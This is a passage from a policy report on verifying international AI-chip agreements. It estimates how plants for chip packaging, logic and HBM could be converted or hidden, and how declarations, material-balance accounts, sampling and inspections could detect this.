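
Suppose a single large plant has an 80% chance of being detected. If the violator uses ten small sites instead, the observer has a 65% chance of finding at least one when each has a 10% chance of detection, and a 40% chance when each has a 5% chance. Dispersal helps the violator only if it pushes the chance for each site below about 15%. This calculation overstates the benefit of dispersal if the sites share suppliers or staff, because one discovery could then lead to the rest. However, finding one site still leaves up to 90% of the output running until the others are found.

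### Does useful output need a large site?

People who think packaging is the easiest stage to hide can point to Tainan, where the work was mostly indoors in an existing building and the machines went in within a year. The usual reply is that useful output still needs large, well-supplied sites, and the industry's choices seem to support this. Besides buying old buildings, SPIL broke ground in August 2026 on a NT$100 billion (US$3.11 billion) CoWoS plant in Yunlin County, according to Focus Taiwan's *SPIL breaks ground on advanced IC packaging, testing plant in Yunlin* (2026). SPIL would have less reason to spend so much on a new plant if small converted sites worked just as well.

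But SPIL and TSMC are trying to serve, as cheaply as they can, a market that buys many millions of accelerators a year. A violator may accept higher costs and need far fewer accelerators. At ten million a year, the estimate from Tainan gives 450,000 to 560,000 square metres of building, more than the whole Innolux plant, and the argument about size is convincing. At one million, a single mid-sized factory would be enough, and at a hundred thousand, size barely limits the choice of building.

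The argument about supply holds up better at every scale. A hidden line for a million accelerators would still need around 300 specialised machines and, each year, two million processors, eight million HBM stacks and the substrates under each package. A converted building can hide the work, but the operator still has to get all of this from suppliers, so an observer who can see suppliers' records has a better chance of finding the line than one who has only overhead imagery.

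## Noticing when a declared plant changes what it makes

A producer that has declared a plant for phone chips or server memory may not need a hidden building to make accelerator parts. It already has machines, staff and suppliers at the declared plant and could start making the parts there. Observers know where the plant is, but they have to notice that its product has changed.

How long a plant takes to change what it makes depends on how much of the line has to change. It can make a new product on the same machines, replace some of the machines, or install a new process that requires rebuilding most of the line. The table gives rough times from the start of work in the plant to volume output, assuming the product's design is finished. Most are estimates based on the cases in this section and the construction schedules above.

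| Change | Logic fab | Packaging plant | Stacking plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product, same machines | 3–4 months | 1–6 months | 1–6 months |
| Some machines replaced | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| New process | 18 months or more | 12–29 months | 12 months or more |

A logic fab may have less to change than a packaging plant when switching from phone chips to AI chips, even though packaging plants seem more flexible because their machines are cheaper and simpler.

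### Changing the masks in a logic fab

A logic fab deposits, etches and polishes layers in much the same way for every product on a given process. The masks, which carry the circuit patterns, make one product different from another. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the 3-nanometre process serves phones, AI and other high-performance computing, HBM base dies, cars and connected devices.

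To switch from phone processors to AI processors, the fab loads a different set of masks and adjusts some machine settings. A mask is a glass plate about 15 centimetres square, so one van could deliver the whole set. If a wafer has 80 mask layers and each layer takes 1 to 1.5 days, the first finished wafers come out after 80 to 120 days.

Designing the chip takes much longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei said customers need one to two years to design a new product. But designers work in offices, possibly in another country, and can finish before anything changes at the fab.

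Huawei has already made this kind of switch. Potkin and Zhu reported for Reuters in *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* that Huawei made its Ascend AI chips and Kirin phone chips at one facility, and had slowed production of its Mate 60 phones to prioritize AI chips. The reporters learned this from people familiar with the matter, not from any change at the site.

Two of those people said that low yields had held back output. Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI dies are larger. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies without one is

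*Y* = e<sup>−*AD*</sup>

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of flaws per unit of area. The reference case's 70% yield on an 830-square-millimetre die implies 0.043 flaws per square centimetre. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres made on the same line would have a yield of 96%. A worse fab, with an 80% yield on phone processors, would get only 16% on the large die, before counting flawed dies that spare circuits could rescue. It could change its masks just as quickly, but it would need over four times as many wafers as the reference fab.

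The most noticeable sign of a mask change may be a shortage of the old product. The reference case's 3,900 wafers a month would take up 13% to 20% of a fab phase that starts 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Each wafer could have held about 640 phone processors, so the switch would remove some 29 million of them a year from the market. Phone analysts might notice the shortage, unless the fab had spare capacity or the company had a stockpile.

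Company accounts can also show a shift. High-performance computing rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66% in the second, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), while phones fell from 26% to 22%. But high-performance computing includes ordinary server processors, and the figures don't identify the fabs involved.

Moving between chip generations takes more work. Wei said in 2025 that TSMC's 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes share about 85% to 90% of their tools, which made conversion easier but "not free". TSMC was then using 7-nanometre capacity to support 5-nanometre production. It was also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, and was still doing so a year later.

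Replacing 10% to 15% of the roughly 1,000 tools in a fab would require 100 to 150 new ones. At three lorry loads per tool and eight loads a day, deliveries would take 38 to 56 days. The operator of a busy fab could easily explain these deliveries as normal upgrading.

Older logic fabs can become part of accelerator production without making processors, and an observer who watched only the newest fabs would miss this. DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly expands WMCM packaging for Apple*, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, says that TSMC may expand 40- and 65-nanometre capacity at Fab 14 to make interposers and silicon bridges.

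### Which packaging machines carry over

Phone and accelerator packaging share a lot of wafer work. TSMC's InFO process, which it uses for phones, prints fine copper wiring around the chip. According to TSMC's *Integrated Fan-Out (InFO) Wafer Level Packaging*, the phone version has no organic substrate and no solder bumps for attaching the chip to one. A line built only for that version would therefore lack some of the machines that CoWoS needs.

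The table compares typical packages. Server processors come in several kinds of package, and the middle column shows high-density fan-out, which replaces the silicon interposer with a layer of fine copper wiring.

| Work | Phone processor (InFO) | Server processor (high-density fan-out) | CoWoS-class accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and plating fine wiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary carriers, grinding and moulding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
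| Mounting HBM beside a processor | No | Possible, but often unnecessary | Yes |
| Handling interposers with through-silicon vias | No | No | Yes, for CoWoS-S |
| Attaching the package to a substrate | No | Yes | Yes, often at a larger size |
| High-power testing | No | Yes | Yes, usually at higher power |

Even where two lines use the same type of machine, the same setup may not suit both products. A machine set up to place small phone chips may not hold a large interposer flat while it heats up. The share of packaging machines that would carry over is uncertain, because there appears to be no public figure comparable to TSMC's 85% to 90% for logic.

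Testing also differs. Amkor (2025) told investors that it was upgrading its testers with more connections and stronger power supplies for AI and other high-performance chips. It was also investing in high-power burn-in, which runs chips hot to find early failures, and in tests of the whole package under working conditions.

The gap between phone and accelerator packaging is narrowing. TSMC's newer phone method, the wafer-level multi-chip module (WMCM), puts a processor, memory and other chips side by side on a shared wiring layer. TrendForce describes it as combining InFO and CoWoS technologies. Amkor says high-density fan-out works well with HBM and will also go into future phones. A line built for WMCM or high-density fan-out would probably need fewer changes to make accelerators than an older phone line would.

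These phone lines will also be large. DQIndia's article cites investors' estimates of 60,000 WMCM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more than 120,000 in 2027. The reference case's 7,100 interposer wafers a month would equal 12% of the 2026 estimate or 6% of the 2027 estimate, although the line would still need extra machines for HBM, substrates and testing.

The argument that packaging is harder to switch than logic is therefore strongest for InFO lines and much weaker for a plant that already packages server processors with HBM or large substrates. Such a plant might be able to start packaging accelerators with new fixtures, machine settings and test programs.

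### Qualifying the line again

A packaging company that changes its product, machines or materials normally has to prove again that its packages are reliable, a process called requalification. Common tests expose samples to heat, damp or repeated temperature changes, and some last 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the samples fail, engineers have to find the cause and repeat the test.

Logic fabs also have to qualify new products, but a mask change lets them keep a manufacturing process they have already qualified. A new accelerator package may combine unfamiliar chips, substrates and glues, any of which can make it bend or crack.

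Amkor's schedule gives an idea of the time involved. In February, Amkor (2026) said that two high-density fan-out processors for AI data centres were in final qualification, and that it planned to start high-volume production in the second half of the year, 5 to 11 months later. The work is for existing customers, one of them new to this type of package. In the second quarter of 2025, Amkor spent about $25 million preparing for several new fan-out products and its seasonal phone work.

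TSMC is also trying to shorten the wait for new materials and machines. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to establish advanced packaging hub in Kaohsiung industrial park* (2026) reports that the company will set up a site in the park to speed up testing and validation.

A violator making accelerators for itself could skip a customer's formal approval and accept packages that fail sooner. It would still have reason to test the line carefully, because bad packages waste good processors and HBM. Requalification can delay a violator, but observers can't count on it taking as long as it does in normal business.

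### Lines that companies have already changed

In January 2025 reporters asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether the company was cutting orders. He said its CoWoS-S capacity would move to CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS that Blackwell mostly uses, according to the Taipei Times. An outsider who saw only falling CoWoS-S orders could have mistaken a change of package for a fall in accelerator production.

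TSMC has changed the mix of work at its Longtan plant several times. In 2023 TrendForce described it as mainly an InFO plant that also did some CoWoS, and said that TSMC had moved part of the InFO capacity to the Southern Taiwan Science Park. TrendForce later reported that, by January 2026, TSMC was upgrading the remaining InFO equipment to make WMCM packages. The plant is still called Advanced Backend Fab 3, so its name would not have revealed these changes.

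Amkor moved system-in-package work, which combines several chips and small components in a module for phones and wearable devices, from South Korea to Vietnam. The move freed space in South Korea for high-density fan-out packaging and testing. Amkor also converted existing building space into cleanroom in 2025 and expects its cleanroom area to grow by about 20% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026.

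None of these cases shows a phone line becoming a CoWoS-class line while keeping most of its machines. Longtan upgraded from one phone package to another, and Amkor is spending most of its 2026 equipment budget on fan-out and testing rather than relying on the old phone machines. This is consistent with the view that accelerator packaging needs different tools, but three cases are too few to prove it.

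### The changing plan for Chiayi

Reports of what each building at TSMC's Chiayi packaging site would make changed before any building started production. In March 2024, Taiwan's vice premier said the first two plants would be dedicated to CoWoS (Taipei Times, 2024). Later accounts appeared in *TSMC issues official response regarding heavy rain floods at Chiayi AP7 plant* (Chen and Chen, July 2025) and *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (TrendForce, December 2025). TrendForce gave another version in January 2026.

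| Date of report | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Panel-based packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | CoWoS | CoWoS | – | – |
| July 2025 | Phone packaging (WMCM) | Three-dimensional stacking (SoIC) | SoIC | Plant 4 or 5, first half of 2029 |
| December 2025 | SoIC | WMCM | SoIC | Plant 4, end of 2028 |
| January 2026 | – | WMCM first, with SoIC and CoWoS-class work also planned | – | End of 2028 |

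The December report swapped the products that the July report had assigned to Plants 1 and 2. Apple needed phone packages in 2026, and the archaeological find had delayed Plant 1, so TSMC may have moved Apple's line to the building that would be ready first. Alternatively, one of the reports may have been wrong. Satellite images couldn't have shown which explanation was right, because the buildings would have looked the same either way.

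If the January report is right, a declaration that Plant 2 packages phone processors could be true in 2026 and out of date a year or two later. TSMC would need more machines for CoWoS-class work, but the site will receive machines for years anyway as TSMC adds plants.

Declaring a building a SoIC plant would also leave its final product unclear. TSMC's 2024 annual report says SoIC stacks can go into ordinary packages, CoWoS or InFO, for both AI and mobile products. The same machines could therefore bond laptop chips one month and accelerator chips the next, if both designs were ready.

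Panel-based packaging, which TSMC calls CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), is a new process. TSMC was expected to start validating equipment in the third quarter of 2026, possibly with a pilot line at its subsidiary VisEra, and to reach large-scale production at Chiayi 27 to 29 months later, at the end of 2028. Machines made for round wafers can't simply take square carriers, so the change would create a long record of equipment orders.

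### Switching memory products

Memory companies can move wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM fairly easily because the same production lines make both, according to *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026). Prices can push production in either direction. In December 2025, *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM* (Chee, 2025) cited a South Korean report that Samsung might use some of its older HBM capacity for ordinary memory. Later that month, TrendForce cited a report that Samsung would convert existing lines to help raise its total HBM capacity by almost half. Both reports could be true if Samsung made less of the older HBM and much more HBM4. SK hynix may similarly delay moving some lines from HBM3E to HBM4 and make ordinary memory instead, according to Digital Citizen's *SK Hynix May Shift More Capacity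 Toward DDR5*.

A stacking plant can make fewer alternative products. Some large server memory modules contain DRAM dies stacked with through-silicon vias, so a plant that makes them already has grinders, carriers and suitable bonding machines. To make HBM, it would have to add base dies, build taller stacks of thinner chips and test many more connections. It would probably need new testers and some new bonding tools, but not a new building.

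Phone memory and flash storage also come in stacks, but makers usually connect those dies with thin wires along the edges. A plant set up for that work could keep its grinders, saws and moulding machines, but it would need equipment to form tiny bumps and join the dies through them, so the change is closer to a new process.

Moving from one generation of HBM to the next should be easier if the plant keeps the same bonding method. The move would matter under an agreement that limits computing performance, but outsiders would see little sign of it. A switch to hybrid bonding would show up more clearly in equipment orders.

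Samsung's Hwaseong Line 12 shows how much more warning a new process can give. Li and Chen report in *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND* that Samsung planned to stop making an older kind of flash memory there as early as March 2026 and use the line for the later stages of making new DRAM. The line could process 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Samsung told its customers about the closure in 2025, and because they had to find other suppliers, the change was hard to keep quiet.

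### What an outside observer could notice

A mask change would hardly affect a logic fab's power or water use, because the fab would process a similar number of wafers through similar steps. Moving from 5 to 3 nanometres could have a larger effect. If a phase with an average load of 119 megawatts added ten EUV machines at about a megawatt each, its load would rise by 8%. The increase might show in meter readings, but the owner could attribute it to an ordinary expansion.

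In packaging, testing may cause the largest change in power use. The reference case produces 2,740 accelerators a day. If each ran at 2,300 watts for ten hours, the average load would be

2,740 × 2.3 kW × 10 ÷ 24 ≈ 2,600 kW

or 2.6 megawatts. That would add about 24% to the middle estimate of 11 megawatts for the packaging plant. One-hour tests would add only 2%. Phone chips use a few watts each, so their tests would add far less heat, but a company can also test accelerators at a different site.

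Water use is a weaker clue because it has changed far more at some of TSMC's logic fabs than it did at Longtan when AI work increased.

Deliveries of machines would be easier to notice than deliveries of chips. Replacing a third of the 280 to 360 machines in the reference packaging plant, at three lorry loads each, would take 280 to 360 loads, or about five or six a day over two months. Staffing might change little because the same operators could run many of the machines. But Amkor said its limited development staff was restricting how many new products it could prepare, so advertisements for HBM assembly or high-power test engineers might appear before production starts.

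| Change | What might show outside | What would identify the new product |
|---|---|---|
| Phone to AI processors on the same process | A shortage of phone chips | Masks, production records or wafers |
| 5- to 3-nanometre logic | Machine deliveries and a somewhat higher load | Machine lists and wafer samples |
| Phone to accelerator packaging | Machine deliveries, hiring and perhaps a higher test load | HBM and large substrates in the stores, or package samples |
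| Server memory to HBM | Deliveries of testers and bonding tools | Base dies and finished stacks |
| A new process | A shutdown, months of deliveries and possibly new gas or water equipment | An inspection and tool records |

An inspector could recognise a change of masks without understanding the circuits. A reticle-sized processor fills the whole exposure area, while about eight 100-square-millimetre phone processors could fit in the same space. The finished wafers would also look different, with about 62 large dies instead of 640 small ones. But graphics and networking chips also use large dies, and some accelerators use smaller ones, so an inspector would still need design or sales records to confirm whether the plant was making accelerators.

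Samples can reveal a chip's process and manufacturer. Fortune (2024) reported that when the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 70 Pro Plus, it found a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. TechInsights could get the phone from a shop, but a violator might send all its accelerators straight to a guarded data centre. A phone's processor also can't show what else the same fab makes.

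Inspectors would do better to sample wafers inside the plant. In the reference case, about 16% of the wafers in a fab phase that starts 25,000 a month would carry accelerator dies. A random sample of 14 wafers would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of these. At 100,000 accelerators a year, the share would fall to 1.6%, and inspectors would need to sample 147 wafers for the same chance.

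Long production times in a logic fab help inspectors notice a change in what it makes. Wafers take 80 to 120 days to finish, so a fab making the reference case's processors would have roughly 10,000 to 15,000 accelerator wafers on its line at any time. It couldn't finish them all before a short-notice inspection, and would have to move or destroy them to hide them. If packaging takes four weeks, a packaging plant could clear its line of accelerators in that time by starting no new ones, and inspectors who came later would have to rely on the machines' records.

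## Writing declarations and checking them

Inspectors need something to compare a plant's records with, and a declaration provides it by committing the state in advance to an account of what the plant contains, receives and ships. Nuclear inspections work in much the same way. States without nuclear weapons report how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the reports.

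Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that even a false declaration can help inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

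### What existing proposals ask of chip plants

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Article VI covers chip production. A technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that is or might be making AI chips, from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips to testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

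The draft therefore covers packaging from the start, but has no rules specific to it. Negotiators would still have to write an annex defining chip plants and the methods for monitoring them. The clause that ends monitoring once a plant has closed or changed to other work under supervision also seems a poor fit for packaging. It makes sense for a logic fab that has lost its lithography machines. But a packaging plant that switches from accelerators to phone chips would still need some monitoring, because it may keep many of its machines and could switch back within months.

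Other proposals concentrate on fabs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest registering key chip plants and keeping a chain of custody, with companies documenting every transfer of components. Inspectors would visit fabs to confirm their capacity, audit their stocks and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart consider these inspections highly feasible and possible within a year. The chain of custody would include packaging, but they propose no separate checks for packaging and leave many details of production tracking to future work.

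*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production. Counting EUV machines works well for a leading-edge logic fab, but a packaging plant has none, and its floor area is only a rough guide to output.

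*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes counting the world's advanced AI chips at the fabs that make them, possibly with continuous video of key machines. This count would give the number of processor dies, and therefore the maximum number of accelerators that could be made from them, but not where the dies were packaged.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to be able to confirm compliance by itself. Three use hardware in data centres: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These check how people use finished chips, so they would help little at a chip plant. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, all of which could cover a packaging plant. Their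 success would depend partly on how many people know about a violation, and a small packaging line needs fewer people than a fab.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Six include tracking chip production and three include fab inspections, but the comparison has no category for inspecting packaging plants. They do argue that the world has few enough fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers to monitor them all or, in the worst case, halt production. They also think covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because the fabs would have to be too large and complex.

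Their argument is stronger for leading-edge logic than for packaging. Investors expected companies other than TSMC to provide a quarter or more of the world's CoWoS-class capacity in 2026, and TSMC seems to have turned a display factory into a packaging plant in about 16 months.

### What a declaration would contain

The draft below covers the basic fields for each kind of plant.

| Field | Logic fab | Packaging plant | Stacking plant |
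|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Address and site boundary | The same, plus any contractor's site that does part of the work | The same, plus the memory fabs that supply it |
| Floor plan | Production floors, basements and exits | Every room that could hold production machines, updated when machines move | Bonding and testing floors, stores and exits |
| Cleanroom area | By floor | By floor and type of product | By floor, with wafer testing listed separately |
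| Tool counts | Lithography machines, by type | Machines for plating, grinding, bonding and high-power testing | Grinders, bonding machines and HBM testers |
| Capacity | Wafers a month for each generation of chip | Interposer wafers a month and interposers per wafer | Memory wafers a month and dies per stack |
| Received | Blank wafers and masks | Processors, HBM stacks, interposers and substrates | Memory wafers and base-die wafers |
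| Shipped | Wafers or good dies, by product and recipient | Finished packages, by serial number and recipient | Finished stacks, by type and recipient |
| Scrap | Rejected wafers and dies | Failed packages and rejected parts | Failed dies and stacks |
| Power and water | Monthly meter readings | The same, with a separate meter for testing | The same |

Packaging plants need to declare the number of interposers per wafer because wafer capacity means little without it.

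Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register their larger clusters of AI chips already in use, and would require an update at least every 90 days. Quarterly updates would also suit a plant's floor plan and tool counts, as long as the plant reported major changes immediately. Receipts, shipments and scrap would need to be reported at least monthly, since a packaging plant might finish all the accelerators on its line in four weeks.

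The first declaration would also have to include stockpiles, such as any HBM left from Samsung's large exports to Chinese companies in December 2024. Inspectors could trace deliveries from a stacking plant to a packaging plant, but a packaging plant that could draw on an undeclared stockpile wouldn't need those deliveries.

### Why packaging needs a wider definition

A treaty could define a relevant logic fab by the chips it can make, such as processors at 7 nanometres or below, whether or not it has EUV machines. Fairly few buildings would qualify, and the industry knows most of them.

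Packaging has no equally clear dividing line. Amkor plans to bump wafers, probe them (test the chips before cutting them apart), assemble packages and test the finished packages on one campus in Arizona. Elsewhere, a different company may do each job, an older logic fab may make the interposers, and a line that packages phone chips may need only some extra machines to package accelerators. A definition based on current products would miss the phone-chip line, and one based on company type would miss some of the contractors.

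A safer definition would include any building that can mount HBM and a processor on a shared interposer, or could do so within a year by adding machines. It would also include sites that make the interposers. The one-year limit is a judgement, but it would cover most conversions that keep the same basic process.

The size threshold matters less for logic fabs, because each leading-edge fab needs its own lithography machines and a very small one would make little sense. For packaging plants, the threshold could determine whether the treaty works. Suppose the treaty exempted plants that process fewer than 1,000 wafers a month, or 7% of the capacity in Amkor's original plan. If a violator split the reference case among ten sites, each would process 710 wafers a month and be exempt. Together they would make a million accelerators a year. Adding up the capacity of sites with the same owner would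 help if inspectors could establish who owned them. The draft treaty already forbids states from splitting up clusters of AI chips to avoid its limits.

One way to set equivalent thresholds is to start from the number of accelerators. For 10,000 accelerators a year, under the reference case's assumptions, the thresholds would be 39 processor wafers a month at a logic fab, 71 interposer wafers at a packaging plant and 223 memory wafers at a stacking plant. If only four interposers fitted on a wafer, the packaging threshold would rise to 213.

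Even a plant making 10,000 reference accelerators a year would finish 27 a day. That is a lot compared with the draft treaty's limit for chips in use, under which states would have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

A low threshold would bring in many firms that have never handled HBM, so it would be reasonable to ask less of them. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues describe how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk and varies the length and intensity of its inspections accordingly. A packaging plant that could make accelerators but doesn't might declare only its location, floor plan, machines and types of product, while a plant that handles HBM would submit full monthly accounts.

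### Checking a month's accounts

Suppose that the reference packaging plant declares that it shipped 83,300 accelerators in a month. With two processors and eight HBM stacks in each package and a yield of 98%, the other figures should be close to these:

- Packages started: 85,000
- Processors used: 170,000
- HBM stacks used: 680,000
- Interposer wafers used: 7,100
- Failed packages: 1,700
- Average electrical load: 11 megawatts

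For each type of part, inspectors can calculate a material balance:

missing parts = opening stock + received − shipped − scrapped − closing stock

The stocks include parts in unfinished packages, and the result should be zero, but counting errors and false entries can hide some missing accelerators. Published error rates for packaging plants are hard to find, so the table uses assumed ones. It treats each test separately, as if inspectors had no other evidence.

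| Test | Assumed error | Accelerators missed in a month | Accelerators missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of processors received | 0.1% of 170,000 | 85 | 1,000 |
| Count of HBM stacks received | 0.1% of 680,000 | 85 | 1,000 |
| Weight of accelerators shipped | 0.5% of 12.5 tonnes | 420 | 5,000 |
| Count of unfinished packages | 1% of 78,000 | 780 | 780 |
| Declared scrap | 5% declared, 2% real | 2,550 | 31,000 |
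| Electricity use | 5% of the load | 13,900 | 167,000 |

Except for unfinished packages, the yearly figures assume that the plant takes full advantage of the error every month. If packaging takes four weeks, about 78,000 packages are on the line at any time, and a 1% miscount could hide 780 of them. It could hide those same 780 all year, but it couldn't hide another 780 every month.

Scrap is a much larger gap because a failure rate of 5% is within the normal range for packaging. If a plant with a real rate of 2% declared 5%, it would report 4,250 failures, of which 2,550 were working accelerators. Inspectors could easily detect this if they can test the scrap. Since 60% of it would work, a random sample of five packages would have a 99% chance of including at least one working package. The draft treaty requires states to treat broken AI chips as working ones until the technical body has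 certified their destruction. Applying that rule to packaging plants would keep failed packages in the accounts until then.

The processor count also depends on where the dies are tested. If the packaging plant receives whole wafers and probes them itself, inspectors have to know how many of the dies were good. The reference plant would receive about 3,900 processor wafers a month. If 75% of the dies worked but the plant declared only 70%, it would have about 12,000 undeclared processors, enough for 6,000 accelerators. It would still need nearly 49,000 more HBM stacks to use them, so inspectors can check the processor accounts against the memory accounts.

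Electricity is the weakest test because much of a plant's equipment runs whether or not it is packaging anything. Suppose 70% of the 11 megawatts is constant and the remaining 3.3 megawatts rises in proportion to output. An unexplained difference of 5% in the total load, or 0.55 megawatts, would then correspond to a sixth of the plant's output. A more accurate meter wouldn't help much, because the main uncertainty is how much electricity each package needs.

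All of these accounts could balance even if the plant packaged parts that never appeared in them. If it secretly received enough processors and HBM to raise its output by 10%, or 100,000 accelerators a year, its electrical load would rise by only 3%, which is below the 5% rise that inspectors would notice.

Suppliers' records could reveal the extra production. Each month, the logic fab would have to ship another 17,000 processors and the stacking plant another 68,000 HBM stacks, unless those parts came from stockpiles. Inspectors could compare declarations from all three plants and request further evidence, such as records of equipment sales and memory makers' customer records.

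Inspectors could also pick packages from the line at random and check their serial numbers against the plant's accounts. If one package in eleven were undeclared, a sample of 25 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. Someone could copy a declared package's serial number onto an undeclared one, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against determined cheating. Inspectors could still find duplicates later, when they checked the chips in data centres.

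*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similar check for chips that have already left the United States. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare serial numbers with those reported to the US agency that administers export controls. But the agency's existing export records show total shipments over time, not what a site currently holds. A packaging plant's shipping list would let inspectors trace chips from an earlier point, but they would also need records of every later transfer.

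A discrepancy would not always mean the plant had cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification of ambiguous findings, then investigate specific points, and only later demand stronger measures such as closer monitoring or a temporary pause. A recount might be enough for a few dozen missing processors, but a shortage of several thousand that continued for months would justify a full count of the plant's stocks.

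### Verifying the design and guarding the exits

Material balances also depend on inspectors knowing where to count. The IAEA therefore requires states to submit the designs of their nuclear facilities, including floor plans. Inspectors check these designs during and after construction, a process called design-information verification. They look around, measure rooms, compare the plans with satellite images and sometimes use equipment that can detect altered or underground rooms. According to Baker, this helps inspectors plan their visits and ensures that the design doesn't make violations easy to hide.

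Design-information verification suits a new logic fab well. Construction takes years, so inspectors can see the floors and basements before machines fill them, and the largest machines are hard to move later. Thorough verification is harder at a packaging plant in an old building, because the rooms already exist and the company can rearrange the machines within months. Inspectors would have to return whenever the company changed the layout substantially.

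Baker also describes perimeter portal monitoring, which the United States and the Soviet Union used at three former missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Teams of 30 monitors lived near the sites and watched the perimeter without entering. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few designated gates, where monitors could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it.

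An accelerator is far smaller than a missile. A plant that hid 100,000 accelerators a year would have to get about 274 out each day, and at 150 grams each they would weigh about 41 kilograms before packing. Monitors therefore couldn't search only large vehicles. They would have to scan or open small boxes and might have to search people, which would be much more intrusive than the missile inspections. Processor wafers create the same problem at a logic fab, since the reference fab's output of about 130 a day would fit in six boxes.

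Monitoring the gates for new machines would be more useful at a logic fab than at a packaging plant. An EUV machine is very hard to miss, and an undeclared one would increase the fab's possible output. Packaging machines are usually smaller and arrive more often, so monitors would need to check each delivery against the declared machine list.

Counters and cameras inside the plant may suit packaging better than logic fabs. In an appendix on AI chips, Baker suggests putting instruments on chipmaking machines to record how much they produce. A counter on a lithography machine can count wafer exposures, but inspectors would also need to know which masks it used. In the reference packaging plant, every accelerator needs eight HBM placements, so counters on the bonding machines could measure output fairly directly. Cameras would have to confirm that the machines were placing HBM and that no uncounted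 machine was doing the same work.

To help track HBM on its way to the packaging plant, inspectors could seal boxes at the stacking plant, then check the seals and count the stacks before the packaging plant used them. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote.

Random, short-notice visits would make it harder for a plant to prepare. Under the IAEA's stronger agreements, inspectors can get access with two hours' notice instead of 24. Two hours would be too short to finish or remove tens of thousands of unfinished packages without leaving traces. The plant could also be required to keep finished packages in a monitored store for a minimum time before shipping, so that inspectors can find those too. Baker proposes a similar holding period for chips in data centres and storage sites.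 For the reference plant, a one-week rule would keep about 19,000 accelerators available for sampling.

These methods work only if inspectors know about the plant. The IAEA's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments later gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate other sites. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear systems, but those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

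Among chip plants, wider inspection powers matter most for packaging, because more ordinary buildings could hold a packaging line than a logic fab. Permanent gate monitoring could not replace those powers, because monitoring 300 possible buildings at 30 people per site would take 9,000 people.

### Trade secrets and ordinary packaging firms

Companies would have good reasons to object to this access. Yields show how well a process works, machine settings may represent years of development, and shipping records show which customers are buying what. But inspectors need some of this information most. If they had no reliable scrap figure, for instance, the reference plant could hide about 31,000 accelerators a year.

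Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors see only what verification requires. At a packaging plant, inspectors could count HBM stacks and test scrap without seeing the temperatures or glues that the plant uses. Some nuclear treaties also protect sensitive information by having the inspected side escort inspectors throughout the visit, provide some of their equipment and examine the rest. The inspectors check the equipment for tampering.

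Baker and colleagues propose another approach for confidential AI data. Both sides would secure a computer that takes in a lot of information but releases only a small result. A packaging plant could submit its machine logs, yields and customer records to a similar system, which would report only whether the accounts balanced within an agreed margin. Someone would still have to check that the plant had entered genuine data, and many of the technologies Baker and colleagues describe still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

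Secrecy is also a weaker objection for information that companies already publish. NIST's page on Amkor's original plan for Arizona gives a capacity of 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million units a month. Amkor has since announced its planned cleanroom area, workforce and types of work, and said that customer commitments exceed the capacity of the first phase. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* that Nvidia will pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in Arizona.

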